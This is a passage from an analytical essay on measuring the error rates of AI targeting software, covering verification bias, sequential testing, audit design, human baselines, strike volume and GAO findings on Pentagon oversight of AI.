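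Extra assumptions can narrow the range. Liu and colleagues obtain a single figure by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded features, those with an observed outcome are no different from those without one. This is hard to believe for targeting, because an operator often rejects a recommendation after seeing something that isn't recorded. A more cautious assumption is that operators are right in at least half of their rejections. At most 100 of the 200 rejected targets would then be valid, and precision would lie between 76 and 86 percent. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends reporting such ranges, with assumptions drawn from knowledge of the field.

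Even complete records might not be enough. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here even when the data include everything relevant. For instance, if operators reject every flagged building next to a hospital, no buildings of that kind are tested, so there is no basis for estimating the error rate among them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using cases on which experts consistently agree. This would be risky in targeting, because operators who had all learned the same wrong rule would also agree.

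The range of 76 to 96 percent also depends on reviewers finding every mistaken strike. If they find only half, 80 of the 800 strikes were wrong, not 40. The error rate among strikes is then 10 percent, and the system's precision is between 72 and 92 percent.

Selective checking also distorts estimates of missed targets. Medical researchers call this verification bias, and *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* illustrates it with a hypothetical cancer-screening programme. Of 500 patients scanned, 100 have abnormal results. Doctors biopsy 75 of them and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91 percent. But if the biopsied patients are typical of their groups, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans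 and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have cancer, and recall is only 57 percent.

The corrected figure depends heavily on just five missed cancers. It would have been 69 percent if the doctors had found three, and 49 percent if they had found seven. An army that checks most of what its software flags but very little of what the software passes over would have the same problem. The mistake is easy to make. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54 percent of 112 studies in major medical journals.

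### How many cases are enough

Suppose reviewers verify 100 strikes and find no errors. The true error rate could still be 3 percent, because a system with that rate would produce 100 correct strikes in a row about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if n cases contain no errors, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 verified cases with no errors, or about 4,700 in total if one is an error.

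The 3 percent is a ceiling, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug side effects, notes that using the rule to assign frequencies can make an effect nobody has observed look more common than it is. The rule also applies to subgroups of strikes. If only 50 of 300 error-free strikes took place at night, the ceiling is 1 percent overall but 6 percent for night strikes.

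When researchers report no harm from a treatment, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly they looked as well as how many patients they studied. The same questions apply to reviews of strikes that find no errors. If reviewers detect only half of all errors and find none in 100 strikes, the true error rate could still be about 6 percent.

If reviewers find errors, they can calculate a margin around the observed rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), on testing AI systems for the conditions in which they are meant to be used, gives the approximation p ± z√(p/n). Here p is the observed error rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For 40 errors in 800 strikes, this gives 5 percent plus or minus about 1.5 percentage points. Halving the margin would require reviewing four times as many strikes.

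Comparing two error rates takes many cases, especially when the difference is small. Suppose a military wants to know whether new software has cut the rate from 10 to 5 percent. If it accepts a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and a 20 percent risk of missing a real improvement of that size, it needs about 435 verified cases with the old software and 435 with the new. At the same risks, detecting a fall from 5 to 4 percent would take about 6,700 in each group. Fifty strikes are therefore probably too few to show that the new version is better, unless the difference is very large.

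These calculations treat errors as independent, which is often unrealistic in war. If each group of ten strikes relies on the same map, one outdated map can cause errors in all ten. With a correlation of 0.2 between errors within each group, 300 strikes provide only as much information as about 107 independent ones (300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)).

### Wald's sequential test

If the system is bad, mistaken strikes continue while reviewers collect a full sample. Wald's other wartime work, on sequential analysis, offers a way to stop sampling sooner. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) traces the method to a US Navy captain who was studying anti-aircraft fire against dive bombers and wanted a rule for ending a trial early. Wald devised one in 1943, and officials thought it useful enough to keep secret for a time.

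The test weighs two possible error rates against each other. Suppose that a military regards 5 percent as acceptable and 10 percent as unacceptable. It allows a 5 percent risk of raising the alarm about an acceptable system, and a 5 percent risk of clearing an unacceptable one. Reviewers start with a ratio of 1 and update it after every verified case:

- After an error, they multiply the ratio by 0.10 / 0.05 = 2.
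- After a correct recommendation, they multiply it by 0.90 / 0.95 ≈ 0.947.

The likelihood ratio measures how many times more likely the record is if the error rate is 10 percent than if it is 5 percent. Reviewers raise the alarm if the ratio reaches 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 and clear the system if it falls to 1/19, or about 0.053. Otherwise, they check another case.

| Record so far | Ratio | Decision |
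|---|---|---|
| 4 errors in a row | 16 | Continue |
| 5 errors in a row | 32 | Raise the alarm |
| 54 correct in a row | 0.054 | Continue |
| 55 correct in a row | 0.051 | Clear the system |
| 3 errors spread over 60 cases | 0.37 | Continue |
| 8 errors spread over 53 cases | 22 | Raise the alarm |

One error offsets about 13 correct recommendations, so a system that makes one error needs 68 correct recommendations to be cleared, compared with 55 for a system that makes none. On average, the test needs roughly 160 cases if the true error rate is 5 percent and 130 if it is 10 percent. A test with a fixed sample and the same risks would need about 290. Clearing the system means only that 5 percent fits the record much better than 10 percent, so a system with a true error rate of 6 or 7 percent could pass.

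The limits in Wald's test also account for checking the results after every case. An ordinary statistical test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm has that risk only if people run it once. A headquarters that ran it after each of ten equal batches of strikes, and acted on the first alarming result, would have a false-alarm risk of about 19 percent.

Wojton and colleagues found that US defence testers had underused sequential methods in recent years. One reason is that test plans often fix the number of trials early on. The methods are also hard to use if scoring a trial takes longer than the gap before the next one, or if the people involved disagree about the result. Both problems are common after real strikes. Scoring cases as results arrive could also cause a false alarm, because a bombed clinic may be in the news within hours, while confirming that a warehouse held rockets can take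 months. To avoid this, reviewers should enter cases in the order of the strikes, even if that means waiting for a slow one.

### When the error rate changes

A constant error rate is a poor assumption for targeting software, because developers update it, armies move it from place to place, and enemies try to fool it. The assumption is reasonable for a batch of shells from one factory.

Averages can hide the effect of an update. If the old version made 40 errors in 1,000 recommendations and the new one has made 20 in 100, the combined rate is 5.5 percent, although the version now in use is wrong 20 percent of the time. Reviewers should therefore start a new count after every significant update. USD(R&E), the Pentagon's research and engineering office, describes fixed configurations for testing as "a thing of the past" and calls for testing to continue after a system enters service. The Department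 of Defense's 2024 manual likewise requires testing to keep pace with changes to the model, but it does not apply to generative AI, such as the language model the Pentagon added to Maven that year.

New terrain is easier to deal with if the testers kept separate results for each setting. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes weighting the results by how often each condition will occur in use. Suppose a system made 16 errors in 800 desert cases (2 percent) and 30 in 200 town cases (15 percent), or 4.6 percent overall. In a campaign with 80 percent of its targets in towns, the expected rate is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 15 = 12.4 percent. The method requires a good forecast of where the fighting will be, and it can't give a rate for a setting nobody tested. Such gaps are hard to fill. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, about the test in which a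 change of sensor ruined a program's accuracy, points out that pictures of pedestrians are much easier to collect than pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles.

An enemy can change the error rate deliberately, for example by parking decoys where the software expects launchers. The system's own success may also change it. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) discusses the idea that a model which affects the world will alter the conditions in which it works. If an army destroys every lorry that visits a depot at night, its enemy may start to use ambulances by day, and the old record would no longer describe how the enemy behaves.

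Operators change too. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of a US defence toolkit on responsible AI, recommends watching for declining human skill as well as changes in the data. If analysts gradually stop checking the software's output, mistaken strikes will increase even if its error rate stays the same.

Wald's original test is badly suited to catching such changes because it ends once it has cleared the system. If it is kept running, a long run of correct recommendations drives the ratio so low that many errors are needed to bring it back up. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a method, now known as CUSUM, that avoids this problem. Applied to Wald's test, it resets the ratio to 1 whenever the ratio falls below 1. If the error rate jumped from 5 to 20 percent, this version would raise the alarm after about 30 verified cases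 on average. A running average that began with 1,000 cases at 5 percent would need about 150 cases at the new rate just to pass 7 percent. The modified test would also raise occasional false alarms, but no more than about one per thousand verified cases while the true rate stays at 5 percent.

Newer methods need fewer assumptions about what a bad error rate would look like. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* treats monitoring as a series of bets. In effect, the reviewers start with one imaginary dollar and bet at fair odds that the system makes more errors than it should. If the system is acceptable, the chance that they ever reach 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, however long they keep betting, so reaching 20 is a good reason to raise the alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also limits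 false alarms and aims to detect a harmful change as quickly as possible. With both methods, someone still has to find out whether individual recommendations were right.

A sudden rise in errors may also mean that the targets have become harder. Hospitals have the same problem, because a surgeon who takes the sickest patients will lose more of them. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* (2011) used records of 23,020 heart operations in Massachusetts to try a version of Wald's test that adjusts for each patient's risk. Reviewers of targeting could test for a doubling of the odds of error. An error would then multiply the ratio by 1.98 where they expected a 1 percent error rate, but by only 1.54 where they expected 30 percent. The adjustment should not excuse errors, though, because hard targets put civilians in as much danger as easy ones do.

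### Designing an audit

The best remedy for unseen outcomes is to check some of the rejected recommendations, either by continuing to watch the sites or by using intelligence that arrives later. Suppose that auditors choose 50 of the 200 rejected recommendations at random and establish that 20 were valid targets. About 80 of the 200 would then be valid, and the system's precision would be about 84 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 81 to 87. Checking 50 cases thus narrows the range from 20 points to about 6. The auditors must choose at random, because if they picked only the rejections that looked suspicious, they would overstate how often operators are wrong.

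Auditors also need to sample the objects that the software never flagged, but a simple random sample is inefficient. In the base-rate example, only 10 of the 9,320 unflagged objects are valid targets, so a random sample of 300 would probably contain none of them. By the rule of three, there could then be as many as 93 valid targets among the unflagged objects, and recall could be anywhere from 67 to 100 percent. Auditors would learn more by sampling heavily just below the cut-off score, where most of the missed targets are likely to be, and lightly elsewhere. They would then have to weight the results to reflect the number of objects in each group.

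How recommendations are checked matters as much as which ones are sampled. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that checking positive results with a better method than negative ones makes a test look more accurate than it is. In targeting, investigators may examine a struck building on the ground but only re-examine old images of a spared one. Auditors should compare accepted and rejected recommendations using the same kinds of evidence, and report separately anything that the strike itself revealed.

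Second reviews should be blind. A reviewer who knows that the software flagged a building, that a colonel approved the strike or that children died will find it hard to judge the original evidence fairly. Headquarters could remove those details and mix accepted and rejected cases together. It could also add old cases with known mistakes to measure how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 20 of 40 known mistakes, or half, then finding 40 errors among the strikes under review suggests that there were about 80.

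Two reviewers may make the same mistake. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* notes that the findings of two people reading the same medical images are likely to be highly correlated. If two analysts review a strike, at least one should therefore have evidence that the other has not seen.

To separate the software's errors from the operator's, a military needs to record the software's advice for every case, even when the operator never sees it. It should also record the operator's own judgement before the advice appears. Reviewers can then tell whether the operator corrected the software, was misled by it or would have made the same mistake alone. When there is no time to do this for every case, a random sample is enough.

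Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, propose an experiment in which advice is generated for every case but shown to the decision-maker in only a random selection. Researchers can then measure how much the advice changes the error rate, even though the error rate itself remains unknown.

Suppose that operators judge 2,000 possible targets, half of them randomly chosen to come with advice. Without advice, they strike 400, of which 60 prove invalid. With advice, they strike 420, of which 50 prove invalid, so there are 10 fewer mistaken strikes. Nobody knows how many valid targets the operators missed, but because the cases were assigned randomly, both groups should contain about the same number of valid targets. Operators struck 340 of them without advice and 370 with it, so they must have missed about 30 fewer with advice. That makes about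 40 fewer errors in total. A difference that large could still arise by chance about one time in nine, so a real trial would need more cases.

Ben-Michael and colleagues tried the method on bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a computer's risk assessment in a random selection of about 1,900 cases. The judge agreed with the computer's recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when shown the assessment, but the judge's error rate did not change. The computer alone tended to do worse than the judge, mostly because it recommended cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. A headquarters could therefore be badly mistaken if it treated growing agreement between its analysts and its software as a sign of better decisions.

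The method is harder to apply in war. It assumes that a decision about one case does not affect the others, but bombing one depot may prompt the enemy to empty the others. The method also raises an ethical objection, because it could hide a warning that a building is a clinic. A military could avoid the ethical problem by showing every no-strike warning and withholding only recommendations to attack, or by running the trial in exercises. Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether it has tried anything similar with Maven, because the Department of War inspector general's report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, is classified.

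Counting every error equally can still give a misleading answer. D'Amour points out that different errors may harm different people. In lending, the bank loses when a borrower defaults, and the applicant loses when an officer refuses a loan that would have been repaid. In targeting, civilians near the site suffer most from mistaken strikes, while missed targets mainly endanger the attacker's own side. Suppose the advice in the experiment had increased mistaken strikes by 10 while still reducing missed targets by 30. Total errors would have fallen by 20. But if a mistaken strike counts ten times as much as a missed target, the harm would have risen by 70 units (10 × 10 − 30). The advice would do more harm than good whenever a mistaken strike counts more than three times as much as a missed target.

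Mistaken strikes also differ greatly in how many people they kill. Forty strikes on the wrong buildings that kill two people each cause 80 deaths, and a single strike on a full school could cause more. An audit of a few hundred random cases would probably miss an error that happens once in several thousand strikes, even if that error accounts for most of the deaths. Auditors should therefore check a much larger share of the recommendations near schools, hospitals and crowded homes, and weight the results so that these extra cases don't distort the overall error rate.

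## Deciding whether a system is worth fielding

Suppose an audit finds that 5 percent of the strikes a headquarters approves with its software are mistaken. To decide whether to keep the software, commanders also need to know how often the same staff would be wrong without it, and how many strikes they would then carry out.

### The human baseline

The human baseline is the error rate of people doing the same task without the system. Famous mistakes are a poor guide to it. Just Security describes two cases involving water jugs. In 2021, a US drone killed an aid worker in Kabul who had loaded jugs into his car. In 2023, an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and three granddaughters, who had also been handling jugs, near the Lebanese border. Both militaries may have misread the same ordinary activity, but these cases can't establish an error rate because nobody knows how often drone crews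 saw people with water jugs and left them alone.

Journalists who visited bomb sites have come closer to a rate. For *The Uncounted* (2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal examined 103 airstrikes by the US-led coalition in northern Iraq and found that about one in five had killed civilians. In about half of those, they could find no Islamic State target nearby, which suggests that people chose the wrong target in roughly one strike in ten. The true figure could be lower, because fighters may have been there and left no trace, or higher, because the estimate leaves out strikes on the wrong house that killed nobody.

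In the Pentagon's confidential assessments, military reviewers found misidentification in only 4 percent of civilian casualty cases. The New York Times' 2021 review of those assessments found that, at the sites the newspaper visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the dead and injured. The 4 and 17 percent figures are shares of the strikes that harmed civilians, not of all strikes. If one strike in five harms civilians, 17 percent of those is about 3 percent of all strikes. The human error rate in that war could therefore be anywhere from roughly 3 to 10 percent, so software with a 5 percent error rate might be better or worse than people.

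If a military undercounts its own people's mistakes, the human error rate will seem too low and good software will look worse than it is by comparison. Supporters of AI targeting therefore have as much reason as its critics to want honest investigations of strikes carried out without it.

A fair test compares a staff using the software with a staff working without it, and gives both the same targets, intelligence and time. The unaided staff also has to be realistic. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that conventional planning involves many people with a wide range of expertise, which builds in checks and balances. A test against one analyst working alone would leave out those checks and make the software look better than it should.

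A fair comparison should also give the unaided staff the money that the software would cost. It might pay for more analysts, or for a simple program that warns of old database entries. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from a Dutch think tank, concentrates on the risks of decision-support systems but accepts that they can help protect civilians by preventing breaches of the law. A program that only issued warnings might provide much of that benefit without adding any targets to the list.

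### Error rates and the number of strikes

A lower error rate can still mean more harm if the number of strikes rises. In the earlier example about Heller's test, analysts alone got 10 percent of 100 strikes wrong, and analysts with software got 5 percent of 1,000 wrong, so mistaken strikes rose from 10 to 50. To avoid any increase, the analysts with software would have needed an error rate of 1 percent or lower.

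The table below adds bystanders. It assumes one civilian death for every five strikes on valid targets and three for every mistaken strike.

| | Strikes | Mistaken strikes | Valid targets hit | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 100 | 10 | 90 | 48 |
| With software, same number of strikes | 100 | 5 | 95 | 34 |
| With software, ten times as many strikes | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 340 |
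| Analysts alone, hitting 950 valid targets | 1,056 | 106 | 950 | 508 |

A supporter of the software could say that it saves 168 lives, because the army had to hit those 950 targets anyway. A critic could say that it leads to 292 more deaths, because without it the army would have stopped at 100 strikes. The arithmetic is right in both cases, but they disagree about whether the software changes how many targets the army attacks.

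If planners have a fixed list of missile launchers, they will work through it with or without software. But if a shortage of analysts kept the campaign small, software removes that limit. Just Security counts faster, larger operations among the risks to civilians. Abraham's account of Lavender supports this concern, because officers lowered the cut-off score on days with too few targets, so they were not working through a fixed list. The war in Iran is harder to classify, because analysts had listed many of the targets years earlier.

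A larger campaign might save lives overall by ending a war sooner. Anyone who makes that argument should have to provide evidence, because armies usually attack the most valuable targets first, and the 900 extra strikes will include more junior fighters and minor depots. The law of armed conflict weighs civilian harm against military advantage one attack at a time, so it offers little help in judging the total. All 900 strikes could be lawful and still produce a result that no government would have approved in advance. The decision to field the system is one of the few occasions when someone can consider the total.

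### Simpson and Müller's conditions

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller proposed two conditions for fielding a system. The risk to non-combatants must be lower than if the army fought without the system, and as low as technology allows. Simpson and Müller were defending some autonomous weapons against Sparrow's argument, but their conditions suit advisory software equally well.

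Risk to non-combatants depends on the number of strikes as well as the error rate. In a district with 100,000 civilians, the 48 deaths caused by analysts working alone mean a risk of about 5 in 10,000 for each resident. In the larger campaign, the 340 deaths mean a risk of 34 in 10,000, seven times as high, even though the analysts are wrong half as often. The same software would therefore pass if the army kept to 100 strikes and fail if it carried out 1,000, so nobody could properly approve it without knowing how the army meant to use it.

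Simpson and Müller require the lowest risk that technology allows, which is stricter than Heller's test that a weapon comply with the law at least as well as soldiers do. Suppose software cuts the error rate from 10 to 5 percent, but comparing each target with a recent satellite image would cut it to 3. An army that fielded the software without the comparison would pass Heller's test but fail Simpson and Müller's. Read literally, their requirement would rule out almost every system, because one more check is always possible. It is more workable if it covers only checks that an army can make at reasonable cost and without losing the target, much like the legal duty to take feasible precautions.

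Simpson and Müller care about the fair distribution of risk as well as its total. Suppose analysts working alone make five mistaken strikes in a town and five in the countryside. With software trained mostly on rural images, they make seven in the town and one in the countryside. The total falls from ten to eight, but the townspeople are in more danger, and they don't benefit from the villagers' added safety. The army could avoid this by using the software only in the countryside.

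A good average record is a reason to give officers the software, but critics of this approach are right that it does not excuse a particular unlawful strike. An officer who bombs a house without checking it has broken the law, even if her software is right 95 percent of the time. Her violation is no reason to withdraw the software, just as a surgeon's failure to wash her hands is no reason to close a hospital with a low infection rate.

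That reply works only if someone actually decides on each strike. If an officer approves 1,000 recommendations in a shift without opening the evidence, nobody has judged any target individually, and the army can justify a death to the victim's family only by citing the system's average performance. The objection succeeds against this practice, however low the error rate.

### Testing and legal review

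In the United States, developers and military testers test software before it enters service. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that machine-learning systems do not behave in reliably predictable ways outside the conditions they were trained on. Tests before a war can therefore expose a bad system, but passing them cannot establish that a system will cope with terrain or an enemy the testers never saw.

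Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to examine whether a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, would break international law. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews of weapons. Software that only recommends targets may not clearly fall under these rules, because a government can argue that it is not a weapon. That argument is weak for a program that influences which buildings an air force bombs, but a government could still use it to avoid a review.

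US legislators have noticed a similar gap in Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomous weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon revise the directive so that its guidelines cover AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including the choice of targets and munitions. Clark called this a "big change". Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, welcomed oversight but thought it would be difficult to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the software improved.

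### The GAO's findings

In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *Artificial Intelligence*, a rare account of how closely Pentagon projects follow the department's own guidelines. It traces the guidelines to a 2021 memo that set out six tenets of "Responsible AI", on matters such as governance, requirements and the workforce. A 2022 plan divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort, of which 29 were unfinished in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, says that people at the Pentagon consider the tenets important, but that a memo lacks the force of a department instruction.

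The GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the armed services and two intelligence agencies, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition.

| Subject | Answers from the ten officials |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Requirements matching the tenets | Four said that none matched |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
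| Oversight bodies | Nine had established them in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up |

The six teams that had identified risks may be in better shape than the other four. Any system used in war carries some risk, so a team that has found none may not have looked. Czyz told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain the uncertainty about monitoring. But teams need to plan monitoring early, because the software has to save the right records from its first day in service. Even the seven positive answers may mean little for accuracy, since staff can monitor whether a program is running normally without learning whether its targets were valid.

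The GAO cautions that ten projects cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The officials answered the survey between June and August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy called for an "AI first" force. Their answers do not show how often a system is wrong.

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the council that coordinates Responsible AI work held no meetings from late 2024 until August 2025, a period that included the survey, and still has no charter setting out its duties. Officials from four parts of the department told the GAO that collaboration could have eased problems they had during that period.

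The way the work is organised also creates a conflict of interest. According to the GAO, the Pentagon gave its Responsible AI Division the job of speeding up adoption by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, while also streamlining policy barriers. Staff who must speed up adoption have a reason not to look too hard for faults. The division belongs to the Pentagon's chief AI office, which used to report directly to the deputy secretary. Since August 2025 that office has been under the official in charge of research and engineering, so a warning must now pass through one more layer to reach the deputy secretary.

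### Staff and speed

The Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon's independent operational test office has shrunk since May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff of 94 roughly in half.

The shortage of experts begins before testing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that officials at several federal agencies said they had trouble getting data scientists and other specialists to evaluate contractors' proposals. In 2023 the GAO recommended that the Pentagon finish defining and identifying its AI workforce, but the recommendation is still open. Until the Pentagon knows how many AI specialists it has, it cannot easily tell whether it has enough to test 378 projects.

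Testers also need access to tools and to information about the models they test. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps told the GAO that Responsible AI tools were unavailable on its classified systems, where much targeting work takes place. The Air Force said that it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. Without seeing inside such a model, testers can still measure how often it is wrong, but they will find it harder to predict when it will fail.

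The Pentagon is also losing the staff who might measure harm to civilians. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found the department had begun to close its civilian harm programme despite a legal duty to keep it. Officials in one part of the department had told the GAO that they did not know what the programme was ultimately meant to achieve. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine that a system built for counter-insurgency would be of little use in a war with China, given the pace and scale of the fighting. That is a fair objection to lengthy checks during a battle, but not to measuring error rates beforehand, which an army can do in peacetime.

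Hegseth made a broader case for speed in a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR, saying that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Delay can indeed lead to more mistaken strikes if the software is good. Suppose analysts alone make 10 mistaken strikes a month, and new software has a 90 percent chance of cutting that to 5 and a 10 percent chance of containing a fault that raises it to 40. If headquarters fields the software at once, it can expect 8.5 mistaken strikes in the first month (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 40). That is 1.5 fewer than the 10 it can expect if it spends the month on tests that would reveal the fault.

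That advantage disappears if nobody notices the fault quickly. Each further month of faulty software causes 30 more mistaken strikes than analysts would have made alone, or 3 on average given the 10 percent chance of a fault. One unnoticed month therefore adds, on average, twice as many mistaken strikes as the early start prevented. The case for fast fielding depends on good monitoring once the system is in use, which three of the ten officials in the GAO survey could not promise.

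Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a Washington hearing on 16 September told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. This was probably the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission, a bipartisan House body that cannot pass laws, lists five witnesses from human rights groups and research institutes, but no serving Pentagon official who could have supplied figures.

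If analysts in a trial have ten minutes for each target and catch most of the software's errors, that is weak evidence of how many they would catch at a headquarters that gives them three minutes. Testers should therefore certify the software together with a minimum staff and a maximum pace. A commander who exceeded that pace would be using the software under conditions that nobody had tested.

### Thresholds and suspension

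Pressure for firmer rules is growing. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for safeguards in the 2027 defence bill. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) propose questions for legislators to ask defence officials about AI targeting and civilian protection. A good question would be what error rate would make the Pentagon stop using Maven.

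A published threshold would settle that question in advance, and it need not reveal where the software fails. The main problem is that a headquarters could meet the threshold without becoming safer. Suppose it makes 60 mistakes in 1,000 strikes, and this 6 percent error rate is over the limit. If it then attacked 1,000 isolated depots and got only 10 wrong, its overall rate would fall to 3.5 percent, even though its total mistakes had risen to 70. A threshold should therefore limit the number of mistaken strikes as well as the rate, and apply separately to strikes in towns.

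Whether a system seems worth fielding also depends on what officials decide to count. Simpson notes that AlphaGo would choose a 90 percent chance of a narrow win over an 89 percent chance of a large one, because its designers had built it to maximize only its chance of winning. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for metrics on how new AI affects the mission. If those metrics count only targets, analysts will have another reason to approve doubtful ones.

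Suspending a system that crosses the threshold can lead to more mistakes. Suppose the error rate with software rises from 5 to 8 percent, while analysts alone would get 10 percent wrong. If the army switches the software off and keeps attacking at the same pace, it will make more mistakes. If it drops from 1,000 strikes to 100, its mistakes will fall from 80 to 10, but it will also hit 830 fewer valid targets. A suspension rule therefore has to limit the pace of strikes too. It could also be narrower, for instance by stopping the use of the software only in towns, or only on database entries that nobody has checked for a year.

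Militaries already suspend equipment they need. The US military grounded its V-22 Osprey aircraft for about three months after a crash off Japan killed eight airmen in November 2023. A mistaken strike is easier to overlook than a crash, because it counts as a mistake only after an investigator finds that it was one. If a command would lose its software after one more mistake, its own investigators will be tempted to call the next doubtful strike valid, so reviewers from outside the command should count the mistakes.

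### Updates and named officials

Legal review after every model update would be impractical. The team that adapted Maven to Ukraine in 2022 retrained its models overnight, and lawyers who had to approve every such change would either delay useful fixes or sign without reading. Directive 3000.09 offers a partial template, since it requires new testing when an autonomous weapon changes, including through machine learning. For advisory software, an automatic test on a fixed set of old cases could be enough for a minor correction. Lawyers should review the system again when it gets a new data source, a new kind of target or a lower cut-off score.

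A review rule that covered only new software versions would miss changes like lowering the cut-off or moving the same model from desert to city. Given the Air Force's complaint about proprietary models, contracts would also have to require companies to report what they had altered.

It is currently hard to say who should sign such a review. In a report on the situation in 2024, the DoD Inspector General found that delays in issuing basic documents had left the AI office's responsibilities unclear. The GAO now cites a directive that charters the office, but it describes a system in which the office issues guidance and the services carry it out, so each could blame the other after a failure.

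Naming one official to answer for each certification would make that harder. She would sign a statement of the test conditions, the error rate found, the pace of work assumed and the known gaps. A commander who then used software tested in deserts to choose targets in a city would have to explain why. If the system failed in the conditions on the certificate, the official would have to explain the tests. This would also answer part of Holland Michel's worry about blaming people for faults that nobody knew of, because the certificate would record what she knew. She would have to remain answerable for it after changing jobs, since officers often move on within two or three years.

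Holding an official accountable for the systems she approves would be unfair if she had no power to refuse them or too few testers to judge them. It could also make her too cautious, because approving a bad system may end her career, while nobody would notice if she rejected a good one. She should therefore have to justify refusals in writing as well, and estimate how many mistaken strikes staff will make in the meantime without the software.
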